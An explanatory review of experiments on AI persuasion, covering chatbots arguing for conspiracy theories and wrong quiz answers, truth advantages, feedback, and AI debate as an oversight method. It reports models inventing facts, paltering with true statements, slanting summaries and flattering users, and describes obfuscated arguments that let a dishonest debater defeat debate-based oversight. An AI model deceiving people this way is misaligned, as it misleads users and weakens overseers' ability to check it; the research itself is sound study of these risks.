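In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger, giving them an average of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. They said the promoting chatbot gave them more new information and was more collaborative than the debunking one, and they considered it no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. Participants in the second experiment gave similar ratings for strength, new information and collaboration.

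Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have found the chatbot that promoted a theory more collaborative because they had chosen theories they considered partly credible, so it was agreeing with them, while the chatbot that argued against the theory had to challenge them. That would fit the earlier finding that people are lenient towards arguments whose conclusions they like, although these participants had only half-formed opinions.

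The ratings seem to conflict with the claim that people evaluate arguments well. Listeners have to go by how strong an argument seems to them, and in these conversations that impression was misleading on average. But the participants may still have been good at judging how well claims support a conclusion. A leaked document describing a plot would be excellent evidence if it existed, so someone impressed by an invented one may have been wrong only in believing it was real.

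### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to be as persuasive as it could but to use only accurate and truthful arguments, even when defending a false theory. It debunked theories about as well as before, but its effect when promoting them fell by nearly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, which left debunking with an advantage of more than 6 points.

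The truth had an advantage because the accurate claims the model could use supported a false theory less well than invented ones did, not because participants had become better judges of arguments. Scott Alexander's idea that debate favours the side with better evidence therefore holds here only when something other than the listener keeps false evidence out.

The result also suggests that the content of the chatbots' claims mattered a good deal, not only their number. Promotion was much less effective in the third experiment than in the second, though the average number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation hardly changed (12.0, down from 12.6). These averages combine both sides, so the promoting chatbot may have made fewer claims than they suggest. False claims had no such advantage in the British political experiments, perhaps because a political position usually has enough true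 facts in its favour, whereas a false conspiracy theory may need invented ones.

Part of the reduction came from the model refusing to take the side it was given. According to an earlier version of the paper, the model did not try to promote the theory about 15% of the time. In the 60 of these conversations that the researchers read, it often began by supporting the theory but ended by arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by about 14 points in such cases. Refusals don't explain the whole difference, though. When the model would argue either side of a theory, promotion still moved belief about 3 points less than debunking did.

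The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o could often identify which of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues infer that many of its earlier falsehoods were not mistakes, since it made far fewer when told to avoid them. Accuracy instructions are therefore more promising than they would be if the model lacked the relevant facts. They are also easy to add, and in this experiment they did not noticeably weaken honest persuasion.

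An operator who wants to mislead people will not include such an instruction, so it protects the public only if developers build it in and operators can't remove it. A fourth experiment tested four newer models that kept their normal safeguards but were given instructions that permitted lying. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that a developer can make a capable model that resists this use. But the researchers found no consistent truth advantage across the models that did argue for the theories. The altered GPT-4o in the first experiment also shows that people with access to a model's training can remove safeguards.

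### How true claims can support a false conclusion

The model told to be accurate still raised belief in theories that were almost all false. It could do this by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. An argument can consist entirely of true claims and still have a false conclusion, because it can leave out facts that would show the conclusion is false.

Some arguments that the moon landings were staged cite true facts. The sky in the astronauts' photographs contains no visible stars, the flag looks as if it is waving, and NASA later erased some of its original tapes. These facts may seem surprising for a real landing to a listener who doesn't know that the cameras were set for a brightly lit surface and could not have picked up faint stars, that a rod held the flag out, and that recordings of the broadcast survive elsewhere. Someone who knows this will see that the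 facts are about as likely if the landings were real as if they were staged, which gives them a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Paltering can therefore mislead people in two ways. A speaker can pick only the favourable facts from a large collection, as in the made-up example of the six true items, or mention a fact without its innocent explanation. In both cases, someone who checks each claim will find it correct. The automated fact-check in these experiments also scored claims one at a time, so it could miss both kinds of paltering. The claims in the third experiment were highly accurate, which means the model had mostly stopped making false statements, but it might still have been giving a false impression.

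The earlier version of the paper gives some evidence that people can be misled without many falsehoods. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the first three experiments. But the researchers did not assign accuracy at random within each experiment, and it varied with the topic. The most accurate conversations may have been about theories that had more real evidence or better-known facts that sound suspicious.

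If people have little protection against misleading arguments, paltering (misleading with true statements) should work nearly as well as lying. In the third experiment, the model instructed to be accurate had a little over a third of the effect it had when it could lie, which is some evidence that people are protected. But the test was not very demanding. The instructions asked for logical as well as factual accuracy, so a model that followed them completely would not have paltered at all. A model told to mislead people as effectively as possible without stating anything false might have a larger effect.

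Separate evidence suggests that language models slant true information when given a goal. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. They asked 12 versions of language models for a summary, first as neutral support for the decision and then on behalf of an institution with a goal such as getting more people to sign up. When writing for the institution, the models tended to put favourable facts earlier and soften unfavourable ones, but they hardly ever left the unfavourable ones out. For example, a possible cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

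No people read these summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slant would change anyone's decision. It probably also understates how much models omit. A model given six facts can easily include them all, but in an open conversation it chooses from everything it learned in training, and nobody has a list of what it left out.

Training on human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of, may make paltering more of a problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined an AI shopping assistant before and after this training. It reports that paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm to users' decisions before the training. Afterwards, the harm from paltering nearly doubled, and it became the most damaging of the misleading tactics tested.

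### Large changes, corrections and public posts

Although promotion and debunking had similar average effects, some other results favoured the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues think that promotion persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon it. One might expect this if true conclusions sometimes have decisive evidence that false ones lack.

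However, some of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but not rise by 40, and the average starting point was slightly above the middle. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs a further test.

Corrections reduced belief to below its starting level. After people had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them that the chatbot might have misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its specific false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

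So a false belief from a chatbot is not especially hard to remove, at least within minutes. But people who had been misled and then corrected still believed their theories more than people who had only heard them debunked. The people who only heard the debunking ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. The correction also came with an announcement that the first chatbot had been unreliable. Outside an experiment, a misled person may never hear such an announcement and may have no reason to ask for a correction.

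Debunking and promotion differed most clearly in their effects on the mock social media posts that participants wrote about their theories. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while promotion had little effect. If real posts followed the same pattern, a misleading chatbot would change its users' beliefs but do little to spread those beliefs to others, whereas the benefits of an honest chatbot would spread.

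One possible explanation is that people are more careful about what they assert than about what they privately suspect because, as *The Enigma of Reason* argues, speakers commit themselves by what they say. Someone whose confidence has risen from 55% to 69% might find a theory more interesting and still not want to vouch for it. This is speculative, and the posts were mock ones, so nobody's reputation depended on them. In the first experiment, people who heard arguments for one conspiracy theory also came to believe others slightly more, although the chatbot had not discussed them.

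### Right and wrong quiz answers

Conspiracy theories may be a special case, since people usually find them intriguing and know little about them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes a similar comparison using quiz questions. Each participant answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. Participants earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to judge the persuader's advice carefully. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Participants knew that the advice might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

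In the first experiment, the persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. People gave the answer Claude recommended 89% of the time when it was trying to be truthful and 46% of the time when it was trying to mislead them. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. These gaps overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because people working alone already chose the right answer 70% of the time. Most of those who gave the right answer after honest advice would have done so anyway.

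A fairer measure is how much the advice changed the odds of a correct answer. If 70.2% of answers are correct, the odds are 70.2 to 29.8, or about 2.4 to 1. Honest advice from Claude raised the share to 82.4%, or 4.7 to 1, doubling the odds. The table shows the same calculation for the other results, including a second experiment in which DeepSeek v3 was the persuader.

| Persuader | Correct without advice | Correct after honest advice | Correct after misleading advice | Honest advice multiplied the odds by | Misleading advice divided the odds by |
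|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

On this measure, honest and misleading advice from Claude or from people had about the same influence, and misleading advice from DeepSeek had somewhat more influence than honest advice. The calculation is rough because it treats all questions and participants alike. About a third of the questions in the first experiment were forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. On these, an honest persuader could only argue for the outcome that seemed more likely and would sometimes be wrong, so the figures for Claude and for people probably understate the value of honest advice. The DeepSeek experiment had no forecasts, but it didn't show an advantage for true answers either.

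People's existing knowledge gave them some protection. Even Claude failed more than half the time to persuade them to choose the wrong answer, and some questions were very easy, such as whether Neil or Lassie Armstrong was the first person on the moon. When people were less sure, the persuaders made up facts. Claude told one person that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* had been Captain Cook's ship. A human persuader said that Darwin's ship was the *Terrier* and claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain.

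Asking for evidence didn't always help. Claude assured another participant that Luther was Martin Luther's first name and that historical documents showed this. When the participant asked which documents, Claude replied that the monastery in Erfurt had listed him as "Brother Luther" and that he had signed some early letters "Luther". A person who is making things up may hesitate when asked a question like that, but a language model can supply another detail at once, so a vigilant listener gets only more claims they can't check.

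Over the ten questions, people became less likely to accept the AI persuaders' wrong answers. Acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline for its right answers, and DeepSeek's results were similar. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one gave the answer it recommended 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% before. So a person who catches a speaker in one falsehood may be less easily misled by that speaker on other subjects. But this requires knowing the answer to at least one question, and a speaker who lied only about obscure matters would be harder to catch.

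### Checking the logic and checking the facts

False conclusions did much worse in the experiments on demonstrative problems, such as the Paul and Linda problem. The arguments there were short and came from ordinary people, so skill explains some of the difference. But the main difference is that listeners could check the arguments against the problem itself, which states everything relevant about Paul, Linda and Patrick. Any argument for the wrong answer has to contain a bad step that a careful reader can find. An argument that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* can instead reason correctly from false claims, which a reader needs outside knowledge to detect.

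*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the much older GPT-3 that supports this distinction. Nearly 600 Americans rated how likely news headlines were to be true, then saw an AI system's verdict, either alone or with an explanation, and could change their ratings. A wrong verdict made people more likely to believe false headlines, and adding a deceptive explanation made them more likely still. But they were less inclined to believe a false headline if the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. This effect was not clear for true headlines that the system called false.

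People therefore seem able to notice some faulty reasoning in a chatbot's answer while accepting its invented facts. Skill at reasoning may not help them spot those facts. Danry and colleagues also gave participants problems like those in Frederick's test and found no clear sign that people who did well were harder to mislead. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's subject were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. They may have been overconfident, or their knowledge may have made the explanation seem more plausible.

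Likelihood ratios show how much a false premise can matter to someone who reasons well. In a hypothetical case, a certain document would exist with probability 0.6 if a theory were true and 0.1 if it were false. A genuine document has a likelihood ratio of 6 and should raise confidence in the theory from 50% to 86%. But a listener may have only the speaker's report of the document. If a speaker who can't find the document invents it with probability *f*, the ratio for the report is (0.6 + 0.4*f*)/(0.1 + 0.9*f*). When *f* is 0.2, the ratio falls to 2.4 and the report justifies only 71% confidence. When *f* is 1, the speaker reports a document whether or not it exists, so the listener's confidence should stay at 50%.

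A listener who is right about what the document would prove can still be much too confident by assuming that *f* is 0. Preventing a model from lying makes that assumption correct, which is why the accuracy instruction helped people who didn't reason any differently. But listeners who can't tell which models have this constraint still have to guess *f*. If they guess too low, a model without the constraint will mislead them, and if they guess too high, they will give too little weight to a truthful model.

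## Trials that add an opponent, feedback or a track record

A listener who doesn't know how often a speaker invents evidence could check whether the speaker's earlier claims were true, question the speaker, or listen to an opponent who wants to expose false claims. People arguing with friends and colleagues can often do all three. Participants in most AI persuasion trials talked once to an unfamiliar chatbot with no one to contradict it, so the trials may make people look easier to mislead than they are. Some experiments have added the missing conditions.

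### Learning whether the adviser was right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four experiments using questions with known answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). In the first two experiments, participants got about half the questions right.

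Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments the adviser was an AI model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. It established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

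| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

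The first two rows come from experiments at different times, so the participants may have differed. The last two come from a single experiment with 420 students, in which chance decided who got feedback. Both comparisons give the same result. With feedback, people relied much more on an adviser that had been right. Without it, four wrong answers in a row did the adviser no harm. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.)

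Feedback did not always protect people. In the third experiment, the adviser argued for a wrong answer in every final conversation, so everyone who followed it was misled. Feedback cut the share of people misled from 48% to 21% when the adviser had a bad record, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the adviser had a good one. An operator could exploit this by keeping a chatbot accurate for months and having it mislead people only when doing so benefited the operator.

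People might have been judging the adviser's reasons or just learning whether to copy its answers. To find out which, the researchers gave some participants a one-line message that stated an answer without reasons. These messages changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. When participants got feedback, a good record made the one-line messages more effective too (25%, against 6% for a bad record), and the researchers found no clear sign that the record mattered more in conversation. People seem to have used the record as a simple clue to whether the answer was right, and the conversation seems to have persuaded them separately.

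These results partly support Mercier's view that an unfamiliar source should have little influence on people who already hold an opinion. An unknown adviser who gave an answer without reasons usually failed to persuade confident participants. When the adviser added reasons, it often persuaded them, even though its answer was wrong and they had started with the right one.

People also trusted a chatbot before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants and some were GPT-5. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 50% of the time. Four correct answers then raised reliance on GPT-5 only modestly, if at all. People lost trust in it only when feedback showed that it had been wrong.

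Even then, participants could not tell why their adviser had been wrong. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had been wrong in all of the first four conversations rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations. The difference matters because someone who suspects a mistake may ask the adviser to check its answer, which is useless if the adviser is lying.

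### When the right answer had an advantage

Jones and colleagues also measured the truth advantage using only conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. In the 677 of these where an AI model disagreed with the participant, the model persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

The gap grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from an estimated 1 percentage point or so for those who were 50% confident to about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confident people were much harder to persuade than hesitant ones if their first answer was right, but only slightly harder if it was wrong. Presumably many of those who were right knew something that contradicted the adviser's false claims. Similarly, nobody who had understood the Paul and Linda problem gave up the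 correct answer after reading a bad argument.

This protection has limits. About 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so feeling sure is a poor sign of having such knowledge. People also often consult a chatbot because they are unsure.

The advantage also appeared only in conversation. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among people without feedback, the AI succeeded 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line messages succeeded 25% of the time when right and 32% when wrong. The right answers were no more believable on their own, so something in the exchange of reasons favoured them, as Mercier and Sperber would expect.

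AI advisers abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. In the sourdough problem, more than half of the models that had to defend the wrong answer of day 5 gave up, probably because anyone can find the error by counting back one doubling from day 10. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although by then the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. A model that more obediently defends its assigned answer may therefore deprive listeners of a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

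In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Arguing for the right answer helped people about twice as much as it helped GPT-5, but this difference could be due to chance.

The difference may arise because people argue poorly for claims they believe are false. The human advisers had answered the questions themselves beforehand. When they had to argue for a different answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if it was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own answer, the gap was much smaller (56% and 43%). If this explanation is right, true claims have an advantage in ordinary human argument partly because speakers are bad at lying, and listeners can't count on the same weakness in a language model.

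People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not, even though they had answered more questions correctly beforehand. Willingness to examine an argument may help people resist persuasion more than knowledge of the subject does, although the researchers measured both by asking people about themselves.

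People without feedback rejected many of the adviser's false claims but, puzzlingly, still trusted it as much in the fifth conversation. In the earlier quiz experiments, people gradually became warier, perhaps because answering ten questions for money gave them more chances to notice errors and more reason to care. Jones and colleagues suggest that their own participants were sure enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

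### People who don't argue back

A conversation protects people only if they use it to raise objections. Geoff Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, tested whether people raise fewer objections when they talk to a machine (Tomaino 2026, *From People to Prompts*). Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's starting view.

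People who thought they were talking to AI argued less and were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking to a human. The same kind of system wrote the replies in both cases, so the difference must have come from who people believed they were talking to. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many explained that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance, so they apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

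This fits the argumentative theory well. If people produce arguments mainly to persuade others, they should produce fewer when they think the listener can't be persuaded. But it also complicates the theory's claim that people protect themselves by evaluating arguments well. In these studies, people seem to have been easier to persuade because they produced fewer arguments in their own defence, so myside bias may protect them as well as their critical judgement.

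It is less certain that arguing less caused the extra persuasion. The researchers controlled what participants believed about their partner but not how much participants argued, and people who are starting to agree naturally raise fewer objections. A test could ask half the participants to write down an objection before each reply.

The result also seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which belief fell by about the same amount whether people thought they were talking to AI or to a human expert. But Tomaino's participants compared AI with someone like themselves, so the two findings are compatible if people also hesitate to argue with experts.

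De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found something closer to the opposite. In informal debates between people and language models, the models changed the views of both their opponents and the audience, but people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. The difference may arise because people are expected to criticize arguments in a debate but not in a chat about exercise. People can also judge an argument harshly without trying to answer it.

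The models in those debates persuaded people but did badly on tests of whether they could recognise a good argument or identify its supporting premises. Maynard expects many users to ask chatbots to judge arguments, and these results are a reason to doubt the chatbots' verdicts.

Telling people what the speaker wants may encourage them to be critical. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a warning that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present only one side. A more specific version also told participants which answer the model was trying to make them accept. As the title indicates, the intervention gave some protection, but a warning that makes people discount everything a model tells them would also reduce the influence of accurate claims. A drop in persuasion therefore doesn't by itself show that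 people have become better at separating good arguments from bad ones.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

A listener who can't think of the right objection may do better if someone else raises it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using this idea to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare such debates with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the adviser.

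In the best-known early experiment, Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Jones and colleagues point out that with a single adviser, more skill instead weakened the advantage of arguing for the truth.

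In Khan's experiment, as speakers' skill increased, the truth advantage grew when they had an opponent and shrank when they spoke alone. The first result fits the view that people are well protected against being misled, and the second fits the view that they are easily misled.

Debates about a hidden text are a special case, however, because the debaters can quote information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues report that in later experiments without this difference in information, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own.

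Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions about Covid-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They then questioned either two versions of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one that argued a randomly chosen side. All the models had relevant sources to cite.

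Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63% to 70%, while with a single adviser it fell from 61% to 60%. The single adviser was still more persuasive when it was right. It corrected 75% of the judges who had started with a wrong answer and misled 51% of those who had started with a right one. But more of the judges who disagreed with the adviser had started right, so these judges gained about 62 correct answers and lost about 71. A truth advantage is therefore not enough to make beliefs more accurate, because a misleading speaker may have more correct beliefs to attack.

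The opponent helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up correct answers. Among judges who were right but not very confident, 12% gave up their answer after a debate, compared with 41% after talking to a single adviser. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about equally often in both formats. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, though they were still overconfident.

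The comparison depends on the single adviser being wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions after advice from a correct adviser and in 37% after advice from an incorrect one. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, judges should be right with probability 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*). This exceeds the 70% they achieved with debate once *q* is above about 0.7, which suggests that debate helps judges only when the adviser is less reliable than that. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people would treat a more reliable adviser in the same way.

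Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific topics, such as "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and went from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. Part of the gain from debate reflects a lower start, since the people who saw a debate began 10 points behind the others and finished 9 points ahead. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so 58% is not far above chance.

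Some judges then discussed the debate in small groups. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, although the argumentative theory suggests that discussion should help. When the researchers instead combined the members' separate judgements in a vote that gave confident people more weight, the groups' accuracy reached 65%. The members may have had little to add in discussion because they had already read both sides' arguments and nobody could demonstrate the answer, as a solver of the Paul and Linda problem can. In such a case, counting people's opinions may work as well as having them argue.

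AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. When the researchers had not told the models what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### Errors that an opponent cannot find

To expose a bad argument, an opponent has to show what is wrong with it. Debate designers have proposed doing this in stages when the argument is long. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed point is simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge then checks only a tiny part of the argument. This is useful because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version of the argument that humans can check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

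In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of such rules with human debaters and judges. They found remedies for some dishonest tactics. A debater could mislead the judge with true claims, so the researchers let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also use a vague phrase and decide later what it had meant, so the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute.

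They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find the factors by trying different values of X.

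Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is unusually hard. But their debaters built less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied, including one about icebergs. To do so, a debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this with more claims. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are probably false, and together they can support almost anything.

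Honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones, so judges can't use length to tell them apart. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge would find no error 98% of the time in this argument and 100% of the time in a perfect one, so a clean check has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. If the conclusion were false only when at least 100 steps were false, 20 checks would miss them all at most 12% of the time, and a clean check would have a ratio of about 8. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or its conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes.

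*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater still divides the problem into smaller claims, but the other now estimates how probable each claim is instead of having to find the false one. This removes the advantage of hiding an error, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A chain of 1,000 independent steps fails this condition. The whole chain is about 90% likely to be true if each step is 99.99% likely, but only about 37% likely if each step is 99.9% likely, and few debaters could tell 99.99% from 99.9%.

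*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents newer rules with a stronger mathematical guarantee, under which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what the opponent does. Results like these concern idealised debaters and judges, so they show which rules could work in principle, but not whether a tired or opinionated person would judge the last small claim correctly.

### What ordinary conversations with chatbots lack

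In these experiments, feedback had the largest effect on whom people believed, and an opponent improved the accuracy of their answers the most. The chance to answer back did little by itself. The experiments could not show the full value of feedback because the researchers deliberately made the adviser's record a poor guide to its last answer. Outside the laboratory, a source that has often been wrong will usually be wrong again. Feedback should therefore help most with an adviser people use repeatedly, while an opponent can help even with a single question.

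Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a career rarely gets feedback on the advice or a track record to judge it by. The results may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and on historical or political questions a clear result may never come. The user can answer back but, if Tomaino is right, often won't.

Conversations with chatbots often lack real disagreement too. Daniel (2026), in *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict*, reports on a study that found chatbots tend to endorse users' feelings and opinions more than people might. A chatbot that agrees with its user gives the user no reason to examine either side's arguments.

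Developers could build chatbots that disagree more. In *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots oppose the most polarised political views of 1,035 people in two experiments, and those views became less polarised. But more moderate views are not necessarily more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) apply the argumentative theory and conclude that chatbots make poor challengers in a group discussion, because chatbots have no beliefs or stakes of their own and people may defer to them. De Jong and colleagues propose that people first form their own ideas, then use a chatbot to rehearse likely objections, and finally argue with each other. They have not tested this proposal.

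A user can also ask a chatbot to argue against what it has told them. That would supply some missing facts, but it would not fully reproduce the debate experiments, in which researchers told each model to win. An operator who wants users to reach a particular conclusion controls both sides of the exchange and can have the chatbot argue the other side badly.

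## Evidence from everyday life and long field trials

Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments had agreed to read an argument or talk to a persuader. In ordinary life, people can ignore a text message or use a chatbot only for recipes. Scientists are unusual because their work obliges them to pay attention to arguments against their own views, so they show what good arguments can do over many years when people listen.

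### Arguments that convinced scientists

In *Scientists’ Argumentative Reasoning*, Mercier and Heintz (2013) reviewed the evidence and concluded that scientists are as one-sided as anyone when they produce arguments, but do change their minds when others give them good ones. The physicist Max Planck had written that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a younger generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If Planck was right, that would count against the argumentative theory, since experts ought to be the best judges of arguments in their own field.

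There is strong evidence that people reason in favor of their own views. In one experiment, psychologists reviewed a fake article whose results either supported or contradicted their own theory. They were much more critical when the results contradicted it, and even rated the article's presentation of the data lower. Researchers who observed laboratories found that scientists blamed nearly 90% of inconsistent results on technical problems. At laboratory meetings, their colleagues rejected these excuses, and junior scientists had to propose new hypotheses. Senior scientists were more likely to start with alternative hypotheses, presumably because they had learned what their colleagues would say.

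Plate tectonics is a good test of Planck's claim. Geologists developed this theory of moving continents and sea floors in the mid-1960s, and it was in textbooks by the early 1970s. By the end of that decade, almost 90% of a sample of American geologists considered it established. If a geologist's career lasts 40 years, retirement would have replaced only about 38% of them in 15 years. So even if every newcomer accepted the theory, more than four-fifths of those who stayed must have accepted it too. Studies of other scientific revolutions have found that younger scientists are barely quicker than older ones to accept a new theory.

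It is hard to know what changed geologists' minds about plate tectonics in the 1960s, because there is no comparison group of geologists who didn't hear the arguments. Some may have followed prestigious colleagues, and others may have kept their doubts private to protect their careers. The closest thing to a comparison is the reception of continental drift, an earlier theory that also held that the continents move. Most geologists rejected it for decades, which Thagard and Nowak have argued was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Acceptance came after surveys of the sea floor had produced much better evidence. Prestige alone doesn't explain that timing, though it may have sped up acceptance once leading geologists had changed their minds.

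These cases also can't show how large an advantage the truth has, because people who look for examples of scientific persuasion tend to pick theories that turned out to be right. One would also have to count the false theories that won over a field. Mercier and Heintz describe a dispute in which a scientist reached a false conclusion by responding to evidence. Robert Millikan held that electric charge comes in units of a fixed size, and in 1913 he supported this by reporting 58 of his 140 observations of oil drops. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft had started out believing the same thing but gave it up because of his own measurements. Millikan was right, but his evidence was selective, and readers could not have known from the 58 drops how many others he had left out.

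Scientists also work under most of the conditions that helped people in the experiments. Their opponents know the subject and want to find mistakes, new data can prove them wrong, and weak arguments damage their reputations. Mercier and Heintz attribute scientists' better reasoning to these conditions, not to a special mental ability. Isaac Newton knew that his peers would examine the *Principia* closely and filled it with mathematical demonstrations, whereas the alchemical notes he never meant to make public contain vague allegories.

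### Why campaigns move so few voters

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in which political campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by phone or at the door. Researchers then compared these voters with others the campaigns had left alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Some campaigns changed people's minds months before an election, but the effect faded before anyone voted. Campaigns had more success in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

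Campaign advertisements also had little effect in experiments cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). They moved people's vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

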